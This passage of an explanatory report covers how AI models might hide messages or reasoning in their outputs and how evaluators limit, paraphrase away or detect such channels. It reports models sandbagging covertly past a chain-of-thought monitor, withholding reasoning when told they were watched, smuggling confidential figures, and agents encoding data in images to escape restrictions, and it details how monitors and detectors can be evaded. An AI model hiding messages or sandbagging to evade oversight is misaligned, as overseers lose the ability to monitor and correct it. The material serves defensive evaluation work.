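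Baherwani and colleagues tried to train the combination into a model. They gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, two school mathematics questions at once, rewarded it for answering the second correctly, and penalised it whenever a monitor detected anything relevant to the second question in the reasoning about the first. The trained model answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Removing its reasoning about the first question lowered that to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the full score, so the model had come to rely on having some text in that position, regardless of its content.

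This is a useful warning about tests that only delete text, but it isn't strong evidence that training can't produce hidden reasoning. The model could still reason openly about the second question and got 94.4% without the earlier text, so hiding anything in that text would have helped little. In every version of the two-question experiment, the model raised its reward in an easier way than by hiding reasoning.

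### What the developers have measured

In the monitoring discussion of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that its evaluations indicate Astra is "not able to perform steganographic CoT [chain of thought] reasoning". The card's overview is more cautious and reports only that OpenAI has seen no evidence of such hidden reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong commentary, calls the claim of inability unjustified. The cautious wording is easier to defend, because a better attempt to elicit the ability might succeed where earlier ones failed.

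The same card documents a sharp rise in a related ability, controlling the form of the chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

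The model could have answered this trivia question from memory, and nothing suggests that the mug helped, so the example needn't involve hidden reasoning, even though it looks as if it does. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without any written reasoning. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI argues that the danger of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that don't require a chain of thought. That is reasonable, but the set of such tasks is growing quickly, so the argument becomes less reassuring as models get better at working without written reasoning.

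Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a similar test. The model controlled its chain of thought better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. This seems right, because writing in lowercase on request is very different from storing a calculation in a description of a desk. A low score would also be weak evidence, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) identifies limitations in current tests of this kind and warns against placing unwarranted confidence in low scores.

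### What a capability test can miss

A model may learn a scheme in training that no tester thinks to request. A request to hide a word in a map would not have revealed the signal that CycleGAN's networks developed. Tailor and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in 706 texts, 675 of them from Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the message could be recovered from patterns that the instructions hadn't specified. Their original checking program missed these patterns, and they added checks for them only after examining what the models had written. They acknowledge that even the extended program can find only the patterns somebody has built into it.

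Training can also produce private signals that most people wouldn't call a code. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for reasoning that led the model itself to the right answer but misled an untrained version of it. The model learned to use ordinary words of hesitation as a cue for which of its own statements to trust. Testing whether it could hide and recover a supplied message would not have detected this.

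A model may also have an ability that it doesn't show, often for mundane reasons. Under one of Tailor's encoding rules, GPT-5.4-mini placed the whole message correctly in only 17 of 400 texts, but 337 of the texts were too short to hold it. Asking for longer texts might have produced a very different score. Anthropic added a prompt from the AI Security Institute to its own tests of how well models control their chain of thought, because earlier Claude models had shown more control with that prompt. Testers should therefore try several prompts, provide worked examples and allow long outputs before they report that a model can't do something.

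A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading Astra's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in 800 transcripts from its biological and cybersecurity tests and found none that would have affected the results. This is mildly reassuring about those tests, but the review relied on what the model had written and did not cover steganography.

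A model that can hide messages isn't necessarily inclined to. Fable hid 50 messages because researchers asked it to, which doesn't show that it would do so unasked. A well-supported finding that a model can't hide useful reasoning would be very valuable, because the model's inclinations would then not matter for that risk. If a model does have the ability, the evaluator needs separate evidence about what it does when nobody asks.

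There is some evidence on whether models hide information without being asked, though little of it concerns steganography. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out an attack in a test environment and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model wrote much less reasoning, although nobody had told it to evade the monitor. That suggests an inclination to withhold information, which doesn't require a code. Dellinger also reports that OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions before the Hugging Face hack, in which they broke out of their intended limits. If so, the agents used such a technique without a researcher asking them to, but encoding data to get it past a filter isn't necessarily an attempt to hide a message from people.

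How easily a monitor catches a model can be a poor guide to how inclined the model is to hide messages. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both smuggled out the same confidential figures. The monitor caught Astra more often, but only because Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments while Sol hid them more subtly. OpenAI notes that Astra's intent to conceal was no lower than Sol's.

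To measure a model's inclination to hide messages, a tester has to give it a reason and an opportunity to do so without suggesting it, then examine many outputs. If a model hid a message in one of every 10,000 outputs, even a tester who never missed one would find nothing in 500 outputs about 95% of the time. A model would struggle to keep to such a low rate on purpose, at least for now. When Anthropic asked its models to take a particular action 1% of the time, without a supplied source of randomness or a procedure for creating one, none took it even once in 4,000 attempts. But a habit left over from training could be that rare without the model controlling the rate. Anthropic's paraphrase test, which checks whether rewording a model's reasoning makes its answers worse, at least doesn't require asking the model to hide anything.

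## Limiting how much an output can hide

An evaluator who can't tell whether a model hides messages can still limit how much information a hidden message could carry. A sender who wants to go unnoticed has to pick an output that the evaluator would accept anyway, so the number of acceptable outputs determines that limit. The evaluator can reduce that number by asking for a simpler answer, requiring a standard form, or having another model rewrite the answer. All of these methods have drawbacks.

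### Counting the acceptable outputs

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a cat and would be equally happy with any of 1,024 pictures. If the sender and receiver have numbered the pictures from 0 to 1,023, the sender can convey any of those numbers by sending the picture with that number. Writing such a number takes ten binary digits, so the picture can carry ten bits. In general, a choice among *n* equally acceptable outputs can carry log₂(*n*) bits, which is the number of times one must halve *n* to reach 1.

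When an output contains several separate choices, the bits they can carry add up. One answer to a four-option question can carry two bits. A hundred such answers can carry 200 bits, because there are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, ways to choose them. A common type of encryption key has 128 bits, so the answers could hide an entire key even though each question has only four options.

| Output | Acceptable versions | Capacity |
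|---|---|---|
| A yes or a no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four options | 4 | 2 bits |
| One company from a list of 500 | 500 | about 9 bits |
| One of 1,024 pictures | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Ten functions of a program, in any order | 3,628,800 | about 21.8 bits |
| A hundred four-option answers | 2²⁰⁰ | 200 bits |

These figures are maximums. A sender that gives a wrong answer as a signal may get caught, and if the evaluator knows every right answer, the sender has no free choices. But evaluators can also underestimate capacity. A model that is allowed to refuse has five options instead of four, which raises the capacity from 2 bits per question to about 2.3, and a comment box may carry more information than all the multiple-choice answers combined.

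Nobody can list every acceptable version of a paragraph, and the versions aren't equally likely, so the usual measure is entropy, which is lower when one option is much more likely than the others. If a model normally writes "can" 90% of the time and "is able to" 10% of the time, a sender that keeps to those proportions conveys at most 0.47 bits per choice on average. A sender that used each phrase half the time could convey a full bit, but an evaluator who counted the phrases might notice.

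Roger and Greenblatt calculated the entropy of answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model. Answers to general requests averaged 783 bits in 1,274 characters, and answers to maths questions averaged 521 bits in 807 characters. Both come to more than 600 bits per kilobyte (about a thousand characters). According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the best steganographic methods can hide nearly that much if nobody alters the text. At that rate, a 4 KB report of about 650 words could hide about 2,500 bits, enough for about 300 characters of plain text.

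### Restricted answer formats

*The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists Yampolskiy's policy of asking only a few multiple-choice questions under "Some Expensive Strategies". *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) puts a related policy in its heaviest class of containment, alongside building the data centre somewhere very inaccessible. Under that policy, the AI answers a small number of yes/no questions and the operators shuffle the answers before releasing them. Babcock and his co-authors expected developers in a race to avoid such measures because anyone who adopted them would fall behind, but thought responsible developers might accept measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude.

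Shuffling the answers lowers the capacity further. Four yes/no answers in a fixed order can form 16 patterns, so they can carry up to four bits. Someone who sees them in a random order learns only how many were yes. That number has five possible values, so it carries at most about 2.3 bits.

An Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and the low-bandwidth Oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) must choose its answer from a fixed list. The paper's main concern is that an answer might persuade its readers to release the AI, but a short list also limits hidden messages. In one example, the Oracle has to pick which company on a stock exchange will have the best-performing shares over the next week. After the week, it gets a reward of 1 if its choice came first, 0 if it came last and something in between otherwise. With 500 companies on the list, the answer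 can carry about nine bits.

For this format, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it. If the Oracle names a company and investors act on the answer, for example, the share price may rise because the Oracle named it. Some answers are also hard to score. If the Oracle picks a research project to fund, nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding one other project at random and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its own choice does, which makes each answer considerably more expensive.

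Small allowances can also combine into a large one. Suppose an evaluator is confident that any five-bit answer is safe but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. The evaluator could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half comes from a list of 32 harmless answers, but there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and nobody has checked that every pair is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the evaluator can verify and reward the first answer before asking for the second. They also require each Oracle to optimize only for the reward for its current answer, since otherwise a single Oracle could spread a dangerous message over many safe-looking replies. An evaluator should therefore keep a running total of the bits that reach each possible receiver, rather than judging every answer separately.

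### Standard forms for code, proofs and messages

Many tasks need a longer answer than a list allows, but the evaluator can still remove choices that don't matter. If a program's ten functions work in any order, sorting them alphabetically removes the 21.8 bits that their order could carry. The sender could get some of those bits back by choosing the functions' names, so the evaluator's software has to rename them as well. It can also standardise the spacing and delete the comments. The people who maintain the program then lose helpful names and explanations.

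Other choices are harder to standardise because they might matter. In Roger and Greenblatt's example, swapping two consecutive function calls might change nothing or break the program, and telling which can require a deep understanding of the whole codebase. They suggest marking down answers that contain unnecessary choices. A coding standard could fix the order of calls wherever possible, and a model could lose marks for illustrating an idea with anything other than the best-known example.

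Their most extreme case is a large prime number for cryptography. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ primes that are 1,024 bits long, so a model that chooses one freely can hide over 1,000 bits in a single number. A reviewer may suspect that the prime carries a message but be unable to supply another suitable one. If the model has to take its prime from a common cryptographic library, it loses almost all of that capacity.

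Mathematical proofs are unusual among outputs because a computer can check them if the model writes them in a formal language. The evaluator can state the theorem, run the checker and pass on only the verdict, which carries at most one bit however long the proof is. But readers who want to understand why the theorem is true need the proof itself, including the optional lemmas and names in which the model could hide information. In principle, the evaluator could demand the alphabetically first valid proof, which would leave the model no choice about what to write, but for most theorems nobody could find that proof or confirm that it came first.

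Standard forms work best when the receiver needs very little. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, had a small language model send each synthetic incident report to one of 16 destinations. The reports also contained administrative details irrelevant to the destination, including one private yes/no fact. They showed that a sender can reveal such a fact completely while its messages keep exactly the statistical pattern of an honest sender's. To prevent this, they discarded the sender's wording and passed on only the destination, in a fixed form. The receiver's decisions did not change.

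After this change, the sender could signal the private fact only by choosing a wrong destination, so the rate of routing errors limits the leak. If the private fact is equally likely to be yes or no whichever destination is right, the message can reveal at most twice the error rate, in bits. The sender in the test was wrong 1.4% of the time, which gives at most 0.028 bits per message. A receiver who guessed the fact from one message would be right at most 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. This was a toy task, but whenever a task completely determines the message, the message can't carry any other information.

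Rinberg and colleagues found a way to restrict a server's choice of words without shortening or simplifying the answer. To pick each word, a server running a language model uses random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Fixing the seed leaves an honest server almost no freedom, so a separate, trusted server can run the same model with the same seed and check whether it would have picked the same words. Small differences in how hardware rounds numbers leave a little uncertainty. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the information that a compromised server could smuggle out to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a large model through its answers would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

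This resembles Taylor's suggestion that the overseer should supply the randomness, and it has a similar limit. The check catches a server that has tampered with the model's choices, but if the model itself has learned to hide messages, the trusted copy will produce the same hidden message and the check will pass. Rinberg and colleagues say that their method offers no defence when the leak is part of the model's intended behaviour.

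### Paraphrasing by a trusted model

Ordinary prose has too many possible versions to list and no agreed standard form, so evaluators can have a trusted model paraphrase it. This replaces the sender's choices of wording with the paraphraser's. Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 study was the first to measure how much hidden information paraphrasing removes.

In each trial, a sender had to answer a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser then rewrote the answer, and a receiver tried to recover the string from the new version. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing. Quality mattered because training would tend to eliminate a hiding method that made the answers worse, and developers wouldn't want a paraphraser that made them worse. The questions were 256 general requests from AlpacaEval and 254 maths problems from AQUA-RAT.

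Roger and Greenblatt built six hiding methods, including the two adapted watermarks, rather than relying on what a model had learned to hide. The methods could call language models any number of times. They reasoned that if these methods were at least as good as anything a model could manage alone, the amount of information that got past the paraphraser would be an upper limit on what the model could get past it. In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. A trusted paraphraser has to be fairly weak, since one that could read the hidden message might also pass it on.

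The study compared two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. In the plain version, it saw only the answer and had to keep all the information in it. In the context-aware version, it also saw the question and was told to keep only what was relevant. If an answer about percentages opened with a remark about the weather, the plain paraphraser would reword the remark and the context-aware one would drop it. The context-aware version removed considerably more hidden information, especially when the hiding method relied on irrelevant details.

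To turn the receiver's success rate into bits, they used a simple formula. If the hidden string is *n* bits long and the receiver recovers all of it a fraction *f* of the time, the estimated capacity is

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

A receiver who recovers a four-bit string half the time gets about 1.05 bits per answer, while one who recovers it one time in 16, the rate expected from guessing, gets none. The formula counts a string with one wrong bit as entirely wrong, so it can underestimate the true capacity, but two other estimates led to similar conclusions.

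After paraphrasing, answers almost always contained less than 2 bits of hidden information. The maths answers were about 750 characters long, so this corresponds to the paper's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than one bit through. The 3-bit figure is an average, and Roger and Greenblatt say it holds only if the paraphraser sees the question and the evaluator penalises odd-looking answers.

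At less than 3 bits per kilobyte, a paraphrased 4 KB report can hide fewer than 12 bits, about half a percent of the 2,500 bits it could hide before paraphrasing. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models. Twelve bits are enough to pick out one of 4,096 messages agreed in advance, but not to convey a random eight-character password of letters and digits, which takes about 48 bits and therefore about 16 KB of paraphrased text.

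The acceptable number of hidden bits depends on the length of the shortest message that could do the damage. In a post accompanying the paper, Roger and Greenblatt give the example of an AI that can read at most 100 KB of text at once. If each kilobyte can hide at most 2 bits, the AI can receive at most 200 hidden bits, which rules out any attack that takes more than 200 bits to explain. They also suggest finding the threshold by training models to carry out a dangerous task together with as little open communication as possible, and measuring how much they need.

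Paraphrasing did little harm to performance in the maths test. In the AlpacaEval test, it lowered the quality score of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 could start only once GPT-4 had finished. Roger and Greenblatt expected quality to fall most in tasks such as poetry, where the exact wording matters.

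On the maths problems, the paraphraser preserved most of what made the stronger model's answers better. The study tested this because a paraphraser that sees the question could simply answer it again, which would leave no reason to use the stronger model. GPT-3.5's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. They also did better than new explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing only GPT-4's final answer.

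The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte comes from two 2023 models and may not hold for others. It may be too high for a model that has to invent a hiding method on its own, without the hours of human experiment behind these six, and too low for a sender much more capable than its paraphraser, which may miss subtleties of language that the sender can use. A paraphraser that weak might also garble reasoning it couldn't follow, making the paraphrased answers worse. Evaluators who want to rely on such a figure should measure it again with the models they are using.

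### What survives rewriting

A paraphraser can miss something conspicuous. Suppose an answer contains an odd 30-bit string, which the paraphraser notices and removes 90% of the time and the receiver would also spot 90% of the time. If the two detections are independent, the string survives and the receiver finds it in 9% of answers, for an average of 2.7 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt point out that such leaks can be large even when the paraphraser usually succeeds, so they wanted evaluators to penalise suspicious answers. One method that took the penalty into account still got an average of two bits through.

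Paraphrasing also preserves a text's meaning, which can itself carry a hidden message. If a model explains gravity with a falling apple, a good paraphrase will still mention the apple, even if the model chose it over a stone as a signal. Zhou and May confirmed in 2026 that messages carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning survive ordinary paraphrasing better than messages carried by keywords. Anwar and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may fail to remove hidden content because researchers have already built hiding methods that resist it, though a paraphraser trained for the purpose may do better.

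Zhou and May also tested a defence. They told the paraphraser which feature of the reasoning carried the message and instructed it to remove that feature while keeping the rest of the meaning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share of messages that the receiver recovered in full fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but was still between 20% and 41%.

The leak is smaller than those percentages suggest, because the messages were only four to five bits long on average. After the targeted rewriting, the receiver misread between 27% and 37% of the bits. Under the standard formula for a noisy yes/no signal, each step of reasoning then conveys between 0.05 and 0.16 bits, so a chain of five steps conveys less than one bit. The defence is therefore strong when the evaluator knows which feature carries the message. But Zhou and May tested it on only one kind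 of reasoning pattern, and an evaluator who doesn't know the feature can't tell the paraphraser to target it.

The drastic alternative is to forbid written reasoning, so that only the answer can hide a message. When Zhou and May told models to give only their final answers, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on GPQA and by 28 to 43 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Few developers would accept that loss on difficult tasks. Forbidding written reasoning would also deprive evaluators of the text they read for signs of trouble.

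Babcock and colleagues suggested adding noise to outputs to remove hidden messages, and JPEG compression did destroy the faint signal in CycleGAN's images. But noise would do little to a message encoded in the arrangement of large, visible objects, just as rewording does little to a message encoded in the choice of examples.

### A bound on bits is not a bound on harm

All these methods rest on the assumption that a smaller leak is safer. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) disputes this. It starts from Lampson's example of a program that hides a customer's data in the amount of a bill. If the customer can't remove that channel, she can at least calculate the most it could leak by multiplying the number of bits each bill could carry by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts this calculation but denies that it measures how much harm the leak could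 do.

Ordinarily, the program does not select the most damaging part of her data, so if it leaks ten bits from a file of a million, they will probably be a meaningless fragment. A *strategic* sender, meaning one that reasons about what its message will achieve, can work out which fact would hurt her most and send only that. Normally the sender would also have to use some of the channel to tell the receiver which fact the message is about. But two agents that know the same things about the world may both see which fact matters most, which makes that fact what game theorists call a Schelling point. The channel then only has to carry the fact's value, which takes a single bit if the fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

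One could object that this is merely data compression, which every capacity calculation already allows for. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the sender is compressing data, but his concern is which information it keeps. The limit on the number of bits is still correct, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. He also acknowledges that computer scientists had already measured leaks by their value to an adversary rather than their length. His contribution is to apply that idea to confinement, where designers have mostly counted bits.

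According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm if the evaluator can establish any one of three facts:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge or conventions they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the number of bits needed to convey the most harmful fact available to them.

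How much it helps to limit hidden information depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a model has access to the records of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have an illness they want to keep private. The model writes a 4 KB report on waiting times, and a paraphraser reduces the amount of information the report can hide to 12 bits.

In the first case, the accomplice wants the full list of patients with the illness, perhaps to sell to an insurer. There are about 2¹³⁸ ways to choose 20 patients out of 1,000, so the list takes about 138 bits. The report can't hold that much, even if the model is strategic and has agreed on a perfect code with its accomplice. The third condition therefore holds, and the limit on bits protects the list, though not completely, because naming one of the 1,000 patients takes only ten bits. The protection is much stronger when a fragment is worthless, as with the stolen model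 in Rinberg's estimate. Copying a model that fills a terabyte takes eight trillion bits, so 12 bits of it would be useless.

If one of the 1,000 patients is a government minister and the accomplice only wants to know whether the minister has the illness, the output needs to carry just one bit. Paraphrasing has reduced the capacity from about 2,500 bits to 12, but that doesn't make the minister any safer, and neither would reducing it to 2. The evaluator would have to get the capacity well below one bit or establish one of the other two conditions.

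Neither of those is easy to establish. An evaluator would need to know a good deal about a capable model's goals and reasoning to show that it isn't strategic. A lack of shared conventions is also hard to show, since Astra could read most of the messages Fable hid in its pictures even though the two had not agreed on a scheme. That test was about *how* to encode a message, whereas Schroeder de Witt's argument also depends on the two agents agreeing on *which* fact to send. He cites studies in which language models settled on the same obvious choice in coordination games. But his own argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment in which models used a tiny channel to pass on the most damaging fact.

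Roger and Greenblatt had anticipated part of this in 2023. They warned that a single bit might be enough for AIs to coordinate a sudden seizure of power, and that limiting capacity would not make that situation safe. They also noted that if the bit gets garbled, an AI that acts on the false signal may openly misbehave and be severely punished. A paraphraser that makes a one-bit signal unreliable could therefore discourage AIs from using it, even without removing it completely. This helps the minister less, since an accomplice who only sells gossip risks little by occasionally being wrong.

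If the task is narrow enough, an output can be limited to less than one hidden bit. The fixed message form that Pandey and colleagues tested leaves at most 0.028 bits per message, far too little to reveal a yes/no fact. But the minister's diagnosis won't change from one day to the next, so the sender can add a little evidence with every message. After 36 messages, the limits add up to a full bit. The evaluator therefore has to apply the third condition to everything the receiver will see while the fact is worth knowing.

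Often the simplest protection is to withhold the sensitive fact from the sender. A model can analyse waiting times without access to anyone's diagnosis, and it can't leak information it wasn't given and can't infer. This doesn't work when the task requires the sensitive fact, as when a model summarises a minister's medical record. For these cases, Schroeder de Witt proposes designing the wider system so that a leaked bit can't cause unacceptable harm, and working on the agents' incentives and common knowledge. He admits that nobody yet has good tools for controlling common knowledge.

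## Looking for hidden messages in the output itself

Besides limiting how much an output can hide, an evaluator can check whether it hides anything by looking for traces that the hiding left in the text. Researchers call this *steganalysis*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 such methods. In the common form it describes, a detector computes a score for each text and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold.

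### Building a detector

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, built a small detector and tested it end to end. They used two open-weight models, each with about seven billion parameters, to generate 160 clean answers to 20 prompts on ten topics. They then hid messages in these answers in three ways. Dense messages ran through the whole text and carried one bit per token. Sparse messages changed only a few words and carried one to four bits in total. The third kind used invisible characters. All three versions could be made for 104 of the answers, so the main test used 416 texts, counting the clean originals.

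Dimgba and Williams built their detector from 17 measurements that might differ between clean and altered texts. Ten measured how probable the wording was according to two other language models, and five measured how much those models' estimates differed. The other two concerned meaning, such as whether the answer addressed the prompt. The researchers used labelled examples to train a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to combine the measurements into a single score. They tested each topic with a detector trained only on other topics, so it couldn't do well just by memorising the subject matter.

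Detecting invisible characters requires no statistics. A simple program that searched for them found all 104 messages hidden this way. It makes sense to run such a scan first, because it takes almost no computation and ordinary text rarely needs these characters.

For the other messages, the evaluator has to choose a threshold. A low one catches more messages but also flags more clean texts. Dimgba and Williams compared a strict threshold, meant to flag about 1% of clean texts, with a lower one. They had another model rewrite the texts the detector flagged, removed any invisible characters, and counted how many messages the receiver could no longer recover in full.

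| Out of 104 texts of each kind | Strict threshold | Sensitive threshold | Every text treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense messages stopped | 51 | 104 | 104 |
| Sparse messages stopped | 1 | 72 | 103 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean texts altered | 1 | 35 | 104 |

Paraphrasing destroyed nearly every sparse message when the researchers applied it to all of them, but the strict detector flagged only 1 of the 104, leaving the rest untouched. An evaluator who paraphrases only suspicious outputs may therefore get very little of its protection. Paraphrasing everything is safer if the drawbacks are acceptable. In a small follow-up, a simulated sender that could switch between kinds of message got more bits through, but the gain was not statistically significant.

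Averages can hide this sort of weakness. One common measure is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random text with a message than to a random clean one, where guessing would achieve 50%. Dimgba and Williams's detector reached 90% overall, but 99% for dense messages and 73% for sparse ones. Another measure, F1, combines the share of messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector's F1 was 0.89, but flagging every text would have scored 0.86 because three-quarters of the test texts contained messages. Anyone adopting a detector should ask for separate results for each kind of message, along with the false-alarm rate at the threshold they will use.

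That rate is also easy to misjudge from a small test. One false alarm in 104 clean texts is compatible with a true rate between about 0.02% and 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 clean texts with no false alarms.

The choice of clean samples matters as much as their number. Yan and colleagues found that 46 of the 60 methods used a collection of tweets, 43 used film reviews and 31 used news articles, and noted that none of these collections is modern. Researchers generally use human sentences from these collections as the clean texts and have a language model write the texts with hidden messages. A detector could then score well just by telling human writing from machine writing, which would be useless to an evaluator who already knows that a machine wrote everything. Dimgba and Williams avoided this problem by using the same models to produce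 both the clean texts and those with hidden messages.

A program can also try to decode a text, rather than score it, using patterns somebody has thought of. When Tailor and colleagues searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages, the patterns they had added to their program produced no matches, so a match in their study was good evidence that the message was there. But they had told the program which message to look for. An evaluator who tries thousands of patterns in search of any short word will eventually find one by chance.

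### When hidden messages are rare

When hidden messages are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in 1,000 hides a message, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of clean outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 contain a message, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean outputs. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

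Dimgba and Williams cite a paper from 2000 in which Axelsson analysed the same problem in alarms about computer break-ins. As in most laboratory tests, messages were so common in their own test that the problem did not show. If one output in 1,000 had contained a dense message, about 5% of the alarms would have been correct at their strict threshold and 0.3% at the sensitive one. The strict detector flagged texts with sparse messages at the same rate as texts with no message, one in 104, so an alarm would not have been evidence of a sparse message.

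A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If the evaluator runs another detector with the same error rates on the 1,098 flagged outputs, about 98 real messages and 10 clean outputs will remain, and 91% of the remaining alarms will be correct. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors that both measure how probable the wording is would probably wrongly flag the same unusual but clean texts, such as poems or lists of chemical names. A decoding attempt or a test of how the text affects a model would be a better second check.

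Alternatively, the evaluator could require a much lower false alarm rate, such as one in 10,000. The detector would then flag only about 10 clean outputs in 100,000. If it still caught 99% of the messages, about 91% of its alarms would again be correct. But showing that a detector achieves this rate requires testing it on about 30,000 clean texts without a false alarm, and few evaluators have that many texts they can be sure are clean.

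A negative result is less reassuring than it looks. By the same arithmetic, only about one in 99,000 unflagged outputs would contain a message, but that rate is low largely because messages were assumed to be rare in the first place. It also depends on the 99% figure, which holds only for the kinds of message in the test, and nobody can measure how often a detector misses a method that nobody has thought of.

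### The least a detector must miss

Better measurements and more data can improve a detector only up to a point. In 1998, Cachin proposed a definition of security that limits every possible detector. It compares two probability distributions. The *reference distribution*, *P*<sub>C</sub>, is the statistical pattern of outputs known to contain no hidden message, and *P*<sub>S</sub> is the pattern of outputs that contain one. As Yan and colleagues set out, Cachin measured the difference by the relative entropy

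*D*(*P*<sub>C</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>S</sub>) = Σ *P*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) log₂(*P*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>S</sub>(*x*)),

where the sum runs over every possible output *x*. If this quantity is at most ε, the hiding method is ε-secure. If it is zero, the two patterns are identical and the method is perfectly secure.

The model in the earlier example normally writes "can" 90% of the time and "is able to" 10% of the time. If a sender used each phrase half the time, the relative entropy would be about 0.53 bits per choice. If the sender used "can" 89% of the time, it would be only 0.0008 bits.

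A detector reduces each output to a verdict, and this can't make the two patterns easier to tell apart than they were before. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, it follows that

α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε.

With no false alarms, α is zero and the first term disappears, leaving log₂(1/β) ≤ ε. The miss rate β must therefore be at least 2<sup>−ε</sup>.

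The relative entropies of independent outputs add up. If each output contributes 0.001 bits, the total after 100 outputs is 0.1 bits, so a detector that never raises a false alarm must miss the sender with a probability of at least 2<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.93. Allowing a false-alarm rate of 1% lowers this minimum only to about 0.90. After 10,000 outputs, the total is 10 bits and the minimum without false alarms is 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.001.

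A real detector can do much worse than the floor, so an evaluator with 10,000 outputs won't necessarily catch the sender 99.9% of the time. If the evaluator counts 10,000 choices by the sender that writes "can" 89% of the time, it would find about 8,900 uses of "can", compared with about 9,000, give or take 30, from a clean model. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean models, the evaluator would miss this sender about one time in six, even if it knew exactly which phrases to count.

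Still, the bound gives evaluators a good reason to keep outputs and test them in bulk. A bias too small to detect in one report may be obvious in a year of reports from the same system. Bulk testing helps less if the system hides messages in only a few of its outputs, since the clean ones dilute the bias, or if it changes its method over time.

Cachin's definition allows the detector unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) gave a computational version, which requires only that no efficient detector can tell output with a hidden message from output without one. It proved that methods meeting this definition exist if one-way functions do. According to Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes*, work by Schroeder de Witt, Samuel Sokota and colleagues shows that perfectly secure schemes, with ε = 0, also exist for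 AI-generated content.

A detector that looks only at the outputs can do no better than guess against a perfectly secure scheme, however many outputs it collects. Schroeder de Witt told Scientific American that observers might notice that an AI had written the messages, but not whether they contained a secret. But perfect security means only that the text is statistically identical to what the language model would have written anyway. Yan and colleagues object that this doesn't ensure the text will look natural to people, and point to experiments in which the text usually breaks off abruptly once the message is complete.

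Most of these schemes also require the sender and receiver to have full access to the same model, including its word probabilities. That makes them a more obvious risk when somebody has tampered with a server than when a model is just writing an answer, because a model doesn't normally control the random draw that picks each word. Dimgba and Williams note that showing a message is undetectable doesn't show that it survives rewriting, which needs separate evidence. An evaluator who can't detect a message may therefore still be able to remove it by paraphrasing.

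### Language models as judges

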